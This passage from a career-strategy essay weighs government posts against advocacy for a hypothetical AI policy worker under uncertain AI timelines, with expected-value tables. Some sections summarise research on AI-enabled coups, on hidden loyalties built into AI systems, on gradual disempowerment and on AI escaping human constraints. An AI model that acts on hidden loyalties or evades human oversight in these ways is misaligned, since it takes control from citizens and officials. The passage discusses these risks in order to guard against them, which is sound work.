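Accounts differ on how much Ball contributed to the plan. According to SmarterX, three officials told the New York Post in 2026 that he had exaggerated his role and had been a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues often ignored. By then he worked for OpenAI and was arguing with senior officials in public, so they had a motive to belittle him. *Dean Ball*, a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, calls him the plan's primary author and the main architect of two of the orders that Trump signed with it. Ball probably wrote much of the text. But Trump had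 ordered a plan in his first week in office, so there would have been one without Ball, and he influenced only what it said.

### Moving between the two

Think tanks supply staff to new administrations and take them back when their party loses. The Revolving Door Project names five people besides Ball who have past ties to his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and have served in the second Trump administration. They include a senior adviser at the government's AI testing centre and Kratsios, a former board member of the foundation. Junior researchers sometimes get their first government job when a senior colleague is appointed and brings them along.

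Many people also move from outside organizations into government or to AI companies. Five of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report had changed employers by the time it came out. One of them, Michael Chen, who studied how to implement SB 53, had gone from Oxford to the California emergency services office, which receives incident reports under that law. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led Newsom's expert group and was now at Anthropic. Advocates, academics and legislators all contributed to SB 53.

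People who move can also lose their access. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball would lead a new policy team there. A month later, Ball suggested that the administration would eventually discourage the use of Chinese models. Sacks asked whether he was arguing for rules that would benefit his employer, and a Pentagon official called him AI's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball's government contacts were less useful to him once officials saw him as a company's advocate.

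### With two or three years left, or ten

Suppose Tess could start at the advocacy group in January 2027, or in a government post that needs a security clearance 15 months later. If transformative AI arrived in January 2029, she would have 24 months in the advocacy job or nine in government, so she would have to be 2.7 times as effective each month in government to achieve as much. The table repeats this calculation for other periods, and for a government post that needs no clearance and takes three months to get.

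| Years left | Effectiveness needed, with clearance | Effectiveness needed, without clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times | 1.14 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.09 times |
| 10 | 1.14 times | 1.03 times |

These figures don't account for seniority, but they show that she would lose far more of a short timeline to the clearance than to ordinary hiring. A congressional or state job could suit her even if she expects transformative AI by 2029. State governments are easier to enter than the federal government, and 80,000 Hours thinks one capable person can make an unusually large difference there because state staffs are small and short on technical knowledge.

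Advocacy is also slower than its start date suggests. A new campaign that took as long as SB 53 would get its law signed around September 2028. California laws usually take effect the following January, which would be just after the two years ended. Moses lists quicker routes, such as an executive order or a bill with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. With two or three years left, Tess would do better to join a campaign that already has a bill and a sponsor. There is room for her, since Jurkovic estimates that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California.

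On that timeline, officials who already have authority should usually stay, because few advocates could match their access in time. An outside expert with finished proposals and friends in the administration could join the government for a few months, as Ball did. Someone whose contacts are all Democrats probably can't, because the next president doesn't take office until January 2029. For most other newcomers, outside work is better, particularly for those good at explaining AI to legislators who know little about it.

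If transformative AI is ten years away, a 15-month wait hardly matters, and an analyst who stays outside government will have chances to join in 2029 and 2033, when new presidential terms begin and administrations do much of their hiring. The choice then depends more on temperament. Government suits people who can spend months getting several agencies to agree on a paragraph and don't mind someone else announcing it. People who think best in public, or who want to change their minds often, will probably achieve more outside, perhaps with a short period in government once they have a proposal ready.

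## Whether governments still decide during and after the transition

Whatever route Tess takes into government, her later years there are worth something only if governments still make important decisions by then. The expected-value calculations put this into a single number, *g*. People who argue about it tend to run together three claims, and a late payoff needs all of them:

1. States keep power over AI and over the companies that build it.
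2. Human officials keep power within those states.
3. Career capital from before the transition keeps its value afterwards.

Governments could stay in power even if policy careers lose their value. A government could seize every AI lab and then replace most of its own staff with AI. Or officials could go on running the country long after what Tess learned about chip rules in 2029 has stopped being useful.

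### Multiplying the chances

Suppose there is a 70% chance that states keep power over AI. If they do, suppose there is a 60% chance that human officials keep power within them, and if both of those hold, a 50% chance that Tess's career capital is still worth having. Then

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.21$$

so she gets her late payoff about one time in five, although none of the three chances is below 50%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who feels fairly confident about each claim separately should do this multiplication before relying on all of them.

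The chances of the first two claims multiply to give *g*, which here is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. On plain decision importance, the ten-year ladder needed only 30%, but that threshold assumed Tess's experience would hold its value. If her influence drops from 5 to an advocate's 1 when her experience loses its value, the ladder wins only if the product of all three chances is above 30%, and here it is 21%. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be at least 67%.

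Promotion four years sooner would lower the bar for the product to 13%, as it did for *g*.

The claims also affect one another. A state that automates its police and tax office gains power over AI companies but needs its officials less, so the same change can strengthen one claim and weaken another.

### What a state can do to an AI company

Leicht thinks states can shape superintelligence because training the most advanced systems takes huge amounts of computing power and electricity, which are hard to hide. A capable state can therefore influence how companies build such systems, who builds them and whether anyone does.

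| Lever | What a state can do with it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Require tests, fine companies, ban a model | Congress can take years, and courts can strike a law down |
| Chips | Refuse export licences, track where chips go | Chips already in data centres keep running |
| Energy | Refuse permits or grid connections, cut the power | Companies can build in another state or country |
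| Procurement | Set terms for the models that agencies buy | Private customers pay for most AI |
| Emergency powers | Demand information, put government orders first | Courts and legislators can object |
| Force | Occupy a data centre, arrest its managers | It stops at the border and needs people willing to obey orders |

The United States may not need new laws to use most of these. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay, argues that current law is adequate for the government to take control of AGI as a military and national security technology, if officials take its potential seriously. Informal monitoring and steering would be easier, and officials could do more of it as AGI came closer. Biden's 2023 order had already stretched the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to impose reporting rules on AI companies.

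The condition that officials take AGI seriously is hard to meet. Officials can't block a model they don't know exists, and companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Outsiders learn about those models mostly from what the companies agree to publish.

Companies are also setting the pace themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on later ones, and to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Dario Amodei recommends for everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

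Dean Ball worries about a later stage. In 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), he says an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". That is much more than the United States produces in a year. But a company that rich would still need buildings, electricity and staff, and a government can act against those. The greater danger is that the government wouldn't want to act, because its army relied on the company's models and its voters' pensions held the company's shares. For the next few years, at least, governments seem more likely to fail through ignorance or reluctance than through lack of power. Someone in Tess's position can help reduce the ignorance, and occasionally the reluctance.

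### How the levers worked in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. The company refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it, then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in place while it considered the case.

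Anthropic came through this well enough to go public in November, in what The Straits Times calls a record-breaking debut. Losing government contracts hurts an AI company less than it would hurt an arms maker, because most of its customers are private. The export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June hurt it far more, because they also cut off private customers. A government's power over a company therefore depends on which of the company's customers it can cut off.

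Government testing of models has depended on companies' consent. The June order on early access is voluntary, and so is the accord that six companies signed in September, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord legally binding. Companies have reasons to cooperate without a law, including what happened in June, but a company that cooperates because it fears an official can stop once that official leaves.

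The European Union has binding rules, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. These powers work because companies want European customers, so they are less useful against an American lab's research on a model it has not yet put on the European market. A British Tess has a similar problem, since American law governs most of the leading companies and their data centres. She should be less confident than an American that her own state will keep power over AI, whatever happens to states in general.

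In China, the Communist Party can control companies. In 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. The economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It is less clear how many officials would keep any power if the top leadership could run the state with AI.

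### What people are asking governments to do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Companies could not use a new model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

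Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the testing and the embedded evaluators, and calls the waiting period promising but too short. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60–90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even with that assumption, none of the delays is long enough to help someone who needs ten years to become senior.

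Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about what would make AI safe. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research now to get one.

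The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than Amodei would. According to *Reason* in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

| Proposal | What would change | Status |
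|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five elements | Mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, power to block models, a waiting period | An essay published in November 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, a pause and a new department | Introduced in September 2026, not law |
| White House legislative framework | A national standard that overrides state AI laws | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
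| White House accord with six companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

None of the first three is binding yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The White House framework would promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies", according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), so it would not create the agency that Amodei wants.

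If Congress did create such an agency, its staff would have a lot to decide. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather officials made them than the companies. Officials with that much discretion would matter in 2028, and because the office would be new, Tess wouldn't have to wait for someone senior to leave.

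### States that no longer need their citizens

Even a state with complete control over AI companies might stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because of elections, but largely because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. A government has to educate its workers if it wants tax revenue, and it can't treat soldiers' families too badly if it wants an army.

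AI could remove each of these reasons for governments to listen to their people. If AI systems produce most of the economy's output, they also generate most of the tax revenue. Automated forces might not refuse orders as police and soldiers can. Judges and clerks apply the law with some discretion, which would disappear if software interpreted the law instead. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their people and listen to them less. Competition makes the change hard to resist, because a country that keeps slower human administrators may fall behind one that doesn't.

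Elections could continue during and after the transition, and officials would formally stay in charge, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Tess might then reach her senior post in 2037, on schedule, but spend her time signing rules that nobody in her office could evaluate.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them. Norway offers some evidence against this concern. It has relied on oil money for decades and remains one of the world's strongest democracies, probably because its institutions were in good shape before the money arrived. But the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens, most of whom work and pay taxes, and some of whom serve as its police. The comparison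 therefore supports strengthening institutions early more than it supports being less concerned.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because millions of people who are losing their jobs and can still vote might well elect someone who stops AI progress, at least in one country.

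Nobody has measured how likely any of this is. Carvalho (2025) describes AGI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions but treats this as a tail risk, whereas Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of disempowerment substantial. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and they expect rules requiring human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their argument shows the direction of the pressure more clearly than the speed of the change. The speed matters a great deal for Tess, since a process that takes forty years would leave most of her career intact.

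### Power in a few hands

Officials can also lose power to other people. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many people, and enough refusals can stop it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that then spread through government. Or a small group, perhaps inside a company, could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

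Humans would still run a powerful state after such a coup, but Tess wouldn't be one of them. MacAskill and Taylor estimate a 13–25% chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything. The chance that officials keep power within states is therefore at most 75–87%, and the possibility of a slower loss of power lowers it further.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that this danger would come before that of AI taking over by itself, because AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping people who already have some power. Ball thinks the military currently has the opposite problem, that it adopts AI too slowly. Slow adoption would allow more time to write safeguards, though armies tend to speed up during a war.

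Officials can help prevent this now. The main remedies are rules requiring government AI systems to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise, checks for hidden loyalties in those systems, and buying them from several suppliers instead of one. Someone has to settle awkward details, such as what an AI system should do when a president gives an order that may violate the Constitution. A clause on this in a 2028 procurement contract could matter more than anything Tess did later as a senior official, and it would stay in effect whether or not she was promoted.

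### Governments that adopt AI too fast or too slowly

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, treat these dangers as two sides of one problem. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everybody, or towards an "absent Leviathan", where companies and other groups with AGI become too strong for the state to govern. Tess needs her country to stay in the corridor, because an absent state loses power over AI, while a despotic one keeps it but most of its officials lose theirs.

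In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock describes the practical difficulty as one of speed. If government adopts AI too slowly, bad actors with better tools can outmaneuver it, but if it adopts AI too fast and without safeguards, it may end up with mass surveillance. Relying on careful human officials helps protect against despotism, but for the same reason it puts government at a disadvantage against companies.

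The paper's remedies include hybrid designs in which people keep meaningful oversight of automated agencies. A sceptic could say that competition erodes such oversight, but software also depends on the institution around it more than enthusiasts admit. Bullock and colleagues mention a fraud-detection system that identified fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was slow to follow up because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

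Ball expects AI to remake government completely. He thinks the American state could shrink towards its eighteenth-century form, with political decisions at the top and an automated technocracy underneath, so he is reluctant to add to ageing institutions in the meantime. The federal government had only a few thousand civilian employees in 1800, compared with about two million now. But he also predicts that government will adopt AI slowly. Agencies that have cut staff can't simply spend the saved salaries on AI, because AI comes out of a separate technology budget. Public records laws make officials nervous about typing questions into a chatbot. If Ball is right about both, the automated state may arrive well after AI capable of running it, and Tess could have a fairly normal career in between.

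### Decisions that come too fast

The strongest reason to think officials will still matter is that an intelligence explosion would give them a lot to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds and perhaps the design of a world government, one after another. The paper notes that if the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours.

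Officials could leave some of these questions to the superintelligence, which would answer them better. But some decisions come before AI is good enough to help, and some opportunities close early. For example, a country that had already won the AI race would have no reason to sign an agreement to share the benefits and respect its rival's sovereignty. The United States and China might sign one today, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources is worth more to either than a 20% chance of all of them.

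Time lags matter most for careers. Terms of office last for years, and replacing people takes months or longer, so whoever holds power when the explosion starts will make many of the decisions. Suppose it starts in 2030, when Tess has been at the Bureau for three years. She would still be seven years from her senior post, and at ten times the usual pace, those years would bring seventy years' worth of technological change. People who already have authority in 2030 would have made most of the choices before she got the post. On this argument, today's deputy assistant secretaries are better placed to influence the transition than someone starting at grade 9.

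It depends on the explosion being that fast, which is uncertain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, includes the possibility that not much happens after a company or country builds AGI. In that scenario, bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments adapt without much trouble.

### What officials would still do

Suppose that by the late 2030s AI systems do most policy work, including drafting chip rules, predicting how smugglers will respond and answering public comments. The work left to people might be authorising decisions, negotiating and answering to voters.

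American law gives most powers to named officials, so a rule has no force until a person with the right title signs it. That would keep people in the process until Congress changed the law, but a signature can become a formality. If an office makes 1,000 licensing decisions a day and Tess has eight hours to approve them, she gets about 29 seconds for each. She would do better to approve the system as a whole and carefully study ten randomly chosen cases each day. If 5% of the decisions contained a particular kind of mistake, she would have a 40% chance of seeing one on any given day and a 92% chance within a five-day week. This is real oversight, though it is closer to auditing than to anything the Bureau would teach her today. It fails for mistakes she can't recognise, and those would become more common as the systems improved.

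Human negotiators may be needed for longer. AI diplomats could find deals that people would miss, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI negotiators that could share secrets with each other and then forget everything but the final agreement. But each government would have to trust the other's AI, or a neutral one, before using it for anything important. People would have to negotiate that arrangement first. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Officials who have spent years on something like that will know whom to contact about an incident, which is an advantage as long as people still handle the calls.

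Voters can remove a politician, and a committee can make an official explain a decision in public, but neither can do much to hold an AI model accountable. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, though it applies more strongly to elected politicians and their appointees than to civil servants, who mostly answer to voters indirectly. Keeping people in charge for this reason could also leave officials taking the blame for decisions they neither made nor understood.

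### What Tess could bring with her

Even where human officials stay in charge, they may not be people with her kind of experience. When Ball was drafting the AI Action Plan, he asked AI models to list every statutory power he could use on an issue, and found them very good at it. Learning those powers by heart used to take an official years. He also says that young government staff everywhere use AI, often through personal accounts, and that it can write the routine clauses of a statute but makes mistakes when simply asked to write the whole statute.

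As AI improves, knowledge of the rules is likely to lose value first. Knowing which office will object to a draft, and why, should keep its value longer, because much of that knowledge never gets written down. Formal authority keeps its value as long as the law still requires a person to hold it.

AI could also reduce entry-level opportunities before it affects senior jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop training people for work they think AI will soon do. An agency that expects to automate its junior analysts will hire fewer of them. That would help Tess if she already worked there, because she would have fewer rivals for each promotion, but it would hurt anyone who planned to apply in 2030.

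A smaller government would have fewer senior posts, each with more power. Suppose her chance of reaching one falls from 50% to 10%, while the influence of whoever gets it rises from 5 to 25. If she keeps an influence of 0.2 when she fails, her expected influence rises only from 2.6 to about 2.7, but her chance of ending up with almost none rises from 50% to 90%. Those odds also assume that posts are awarded on merit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that government officials already choose their advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. If a future president fills a few dozen remaining posts this way, a year on the winning campaign may help her more than ten years at the Commerce Department.

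## The value of keeping options open while arrival dates are uncertain

In 2026, Tess could choose a job that suits several of these futures and leave the choice of a longer path until later, when she may know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to change course. It can be a reason to choose one career over another that otherwise looks equally good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 40% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late. A flexible job, such as a policy fellowship, is worth 10 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. A long credential is worth 1 if AI comes early and 12 if it comes late. Both options average 7.6. But if the flexible worker would learn in time that AI will be late, she could switch to a slower path worth 9, which is less than the credential's 12 because she starts it later. Being able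 to switch raises the flexible job's average to 9.4.

| | AI comes early (40%) | AI comes late (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible job, never switches | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Long credential | 1 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Flexible job, switches if AI is late | 10 | 9 | 9.4 |

She gains 1.8 only if she hears the news in time. If the chance of that is *q*, her expected gain is 1.8*q*. Keeping her options open can also make her work less valuable before she switches. If the flexible job were worth 20% less than in the table until then, she would need a *q* of about 0.6 to match the credential.

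The news can also be wrong. Suppose the slower path is worth only 1 if AI comes early after all. Switching then gains her 3 if AI is late and loses her 9 if it is early, so she should switch only if the news raises her confidence that AI will be late from 60% to at least 75%.

A student can also change course, by dropping out. If she always learned of early arrival in time to leave for work worth 5, the credential would average 9.2, almost as much as the flexible job. How realistic this is depends on where she would go. An advocacy group might take her within weeks, but getting a government post that needs a clearance could easily take more than a year, and by then it might be too late.

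### Planning on a distribution

Toby Ord argues in *broad timelines* that most people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed forecasters disagree by decades, so anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that most of the others are wrong. Many forecasters are also unsure of their own dates. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands Kokotajlo's spring forecast and concludes that AI could arrive anytime from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance of falling outside that range.

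Some people take this uncertainty to mean they can believe whichever date suits them. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), based on an 80,000 Hours interview, compares them to officials in a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them.

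Others want to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until events are already unfolding, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. If he is right, *q* is low. Late arrival is particularly hard to confirm, because for years the only sign would be that expert-level AI had not yet arrived. Suppose Tess counts any arrival after January 2033 as late. Kokotajlo's spring figures put the chance of that at 37%. If expert-level AI had not arrived by January 2029, the same figures would put the chance at 51%, well short of the 75% she needs before switching.

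Forecasters do learn from other evidence, as they did this November, but their views can reverse, as Greenblatt's did between 2025 and spring 2026. Someone who started a PhD because his forecast had moved later would have had reason to regret it within months.

### Projects that take five or ten years

Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but he worries that people already working on AI safety may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it. His list of work that takes several years to produce results includes advancing in a government career, founding a research field, building an organisation and finishing a PhD. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage giving to charity, has grown to more than 10,000 members in 17 years.

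Toby Ord's own example of a slow project is a book that would take five years but keep 80% of its expected value. He wasn't sure he should write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Afterwards he thought there was no time for another book, and he now believes he gave too much weight to the argument that time was short.

In the interview, Ord says people are too influenced by the regret they would feel if AI arrived just as they finished their work. An author whose book was at the printer's would feel foolish, but that doesn't show that starting the book was a mistake.

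Ord's guess that the best five-to-ten-year option stays the best about half the time depends on his forecast. A project that keeps 80% of its value only has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative, before any bonus for early work. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at almost everything would arrive before 2028. Ord's threshold for transformative AI is different, but if such AI would make the project useless, a five-year project would have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as the quick alternative. On their forecast, fewer than half of the slow options would probably still be the best.

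His examples also support some slow plans more than others. An organisation can recruit members who recruit more members, and a book can reach thousands of readers, but a promotion at the Bureau doesn't multiply like that. Ord does defend government careers specifically. In the same interview he said that someone with, for example, a 50% chance of a senior AI policy post by 2035 would be making a very reasonable choice. Drawing a straight line between the dates in his forecast gives about a 64% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the start of 2035. The chance of getting the post before AI arrives is then about 32%, so if the years before the post had no value, the post would have to be worth about three times the person's alternative. Tess's invented fivefold advantage would be enough, but a twofold one would not.

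### Whether early work still helps later

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer well to late arrival, and work aimed at late arrival to transfer less well to early arrival. The option example similarly assumes that the flexible job keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, while the credential keeps only a twelfth if AI comes early. If the flexible job were worth 10 whenever AI came, the credential would have to be worth 16 in the late case, rather than 12, to match it. If the flexible job were worth only 3 in the late case, the credential would have to be worth only 9.

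In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd describes a similar argument for acting as if AI will come soon, which is that people who do this and turn out to be wrong can probably still find something else to do. Biden's executive order gives some support to the idea that early work lasts, because California used the order's computing threshold in a law passed after Trump revoked the order.

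But policies can also turn out badly later, as chip controls might if they push China to build its own chip industry. A reader who replied to Greenblatt thought AI companies had already done harm by using the possibility of early arrival to justify advancing the technology.

The claim is more convincing for people than for policies. If Tess spends 2027 on a chip bill that is useless by 2035, she will still know how to write another one. If AI comes early, how well a slow path serves her depends on what she does along the way. Another reader complained that people rule out PhDs as if students could achieve nothing before they graduate, even though students have flexible schedules and a campus full of people to organise. The Bureau would give Tess work on chip rules from her first year, so it should serve her better than most credentials if AI comes early.

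Todd also makes a case for a slower path, since someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He suggests aiming for a date a little later than the shortest scenario, around the point where a person's growing ability to help crosses the falling leverage of the work. More precisely, Tess's impact peaks when her influence stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. In this invented example, her influence grows by 38% a year, or 2.6-fold in three years, which wouldn't quite keep up if leverage fell to a third of its starting level over that time. If the same fall took six years, her influence would grow almost sevenfold and she would do better to aim for the later date.

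### Assets that last and choices that narrow

Contacts, drafting skill and general knowledge of how government works should all be useful whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2038. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Qureshi (2026) reports that Todd lists social skills and messy real-world judgement calls among the abilities that will be hard to automate fully. Much policy work relies on these abilities. Drafting skill is the least secure of the three because AI can already write routine clauses, but someone still has to decide what a clause should do and judge which office will oppose it.

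A network of contacts lasts longer if it is spread out. One made up entirely of a single senator's staff could disappear after an election, whereas a few friends in each of several offices will probably include someone useful whoever wins. Junior contacts can also become more useful with time, since the legislative assistants Tess meets in 2027 may be running offices by 2035.

A civil service job keeps more options open than it seems to, because long-standing federal rules normally let anyone who has completed three years of continuous permanent service apply to return at any later date without competing against the general public. An employee who qualifies could leave for an advocacy group in 2030 and come back in 2034, though they would have lost their place in line for promotion and their security clearance might have lapsed.

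Ties to one party help Tess when that party holds power and hurt her when the other does. Until January 2029, a Republican has a much better chance of a political appointment than a Democrat, so Republican ties are most useful in the executive branch if transformative AI arrives early. If each party has an even chance of winning each presidential election, a Democrat has a 50% chance of an opening in 2029 and a 75% chance of at least one by January 2033. Congressional jobs are easier for Democrats to get after November's elections, but they would also tie Tess to a party. A permanent civil servant can mostly avoid choosing a party, and if Tess were British, she could avoid it in almost all posts, including most senior ones.

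Public statements can narrow her options for longer. Ord warns against predictions that discredit people when the date passes. He expects *AI 2027* to cause some loss of credibility because the press reported an illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. But she may also miss opportunities if she says nothing in public, since Dean Ball got his White House job partly by writing a newsletter.

Tess could avoid both problems by giving a range. Ord has suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Less than a year later, that wording already sounds too mild for some of those forecasters, so she would need to put a date on whatever she wrote.

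A long degree limits Tess's options mainly while she is enrolled. She can keep more of them open by choosing a programme that lets her take a leave of absence, as Levin did, or one she can attend in the evenings while working. She would also do well to avoid research that is useful only if AI arrives in a particular period. A thesis on how agencies enforce technical rules, for example, would be useful across a wider range of arrival dates than one on the chip rules of 2027.

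### Trying the ladder first

In her first two years at the Bureau, Tess may learn very little about when transformative AI will arrive, but she could learn a lot about herself. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes climbing through government as an aptitude. People can find out whether they are good at it.

This could matter more to her than news about AI. Suppose she has a 50% chance of being good at it. If she is, she becomes senior in 2037 with an influence of 5; otherwise her influence stays at 0.2. If there is also a 50% chance that government still makes the decisions after 2036, a Bureau career is worth 64 on average in plain decision importance, compared with 80 for advocacy.

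Now suppose she can tell by the end of 2028 whether she is good at climbing, and becomes an advocate if she isn't. The career is worth 112 if she stays and 68 if she leaves, for an average of 90, so trying the Bureau is better than going straight into advocacy. If she didn't find out until the end of 2032, the average would fall to 80 and the advantage would be gone. So she should look for signs early, such as whether colleagues bring her their questions and whether people who started when she did are moving up faster.

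Under Levin's DIAL weights, this doesn't make the ten-year career ladder better than advocacy. The ladder is worse even if she is certain to be promoted, so finding out sooner only helps her decide when to stop.

### Spreading people across dates

A community can have some people advancing at the Bureau while others campaign outside it, which no one person can do over the same ten years. This changes what the community's members should do.

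Suppose 100 people each choose between advocacy, with an influence of 1 whenever AI comes, and Tess's ladder, with an influence of 0.2 if AI comes early and 5 if it comes late. The chance of early arrival is still 40%, and early work counts three times as much, the ratio Levin assumes between 2028 and the years just after it. Someone who considers only her own career gets 3 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 from advocacy and 3 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.24 from the ladder. If all 100 reasoned this way, they would all choose the ladder, and if AI came early, they would have the combined influence of only 20 advocates.

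That calculation treats the hundredth official as being as useful as the first. If every doubling of total influence does the same amount of good instead, and *a* of the 100 people are advocates, the community should choose *a* to maximise

$$1.2\,\ln\big(a + 0.2(100-a)\big) + 0.6\,\ln\big(a + 5(100-a)\big)$$

The first logarithm is for early arrival and the second for late arrival. The best value of *a* is 75, which leaves 25 people on ladders. The table shows how this split changes when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

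| Assumption changed | People out of 100 on ladders |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| No bonus for early work | 65 |
| Senior influence 10, not 5 | 34 |
| Senior influence 2, not 5 | 0 |
| Even odds that government still decides if AI comes late | 5 |

So a community can have good reason to keep some people in government careers even if it thinks early work is worth three times as much, but the right number of people could be small. That number is zero if a senior official has only twice an advocate's influence, because the advocates would still be useful if AI came late.

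The best choice for the next person also depends on what everyone else has chosen. Under the original assumptions, a newcomer would do about 40% more good by joining a ladder than by becoming an advocate if only 10 people were on ladders, but about 36% less if 50 were.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people are on each kind of path. Ord sees many more appeals for work aimed at very early arrival than at late arrival, and thinks the community probably undervalues plans that need five years or more. Jurkovic believes most non-technical people in AI safety are on plans that are too slow. Both could be describing the community correctly, since people may be appealing for fast work so often because too few are doing it.

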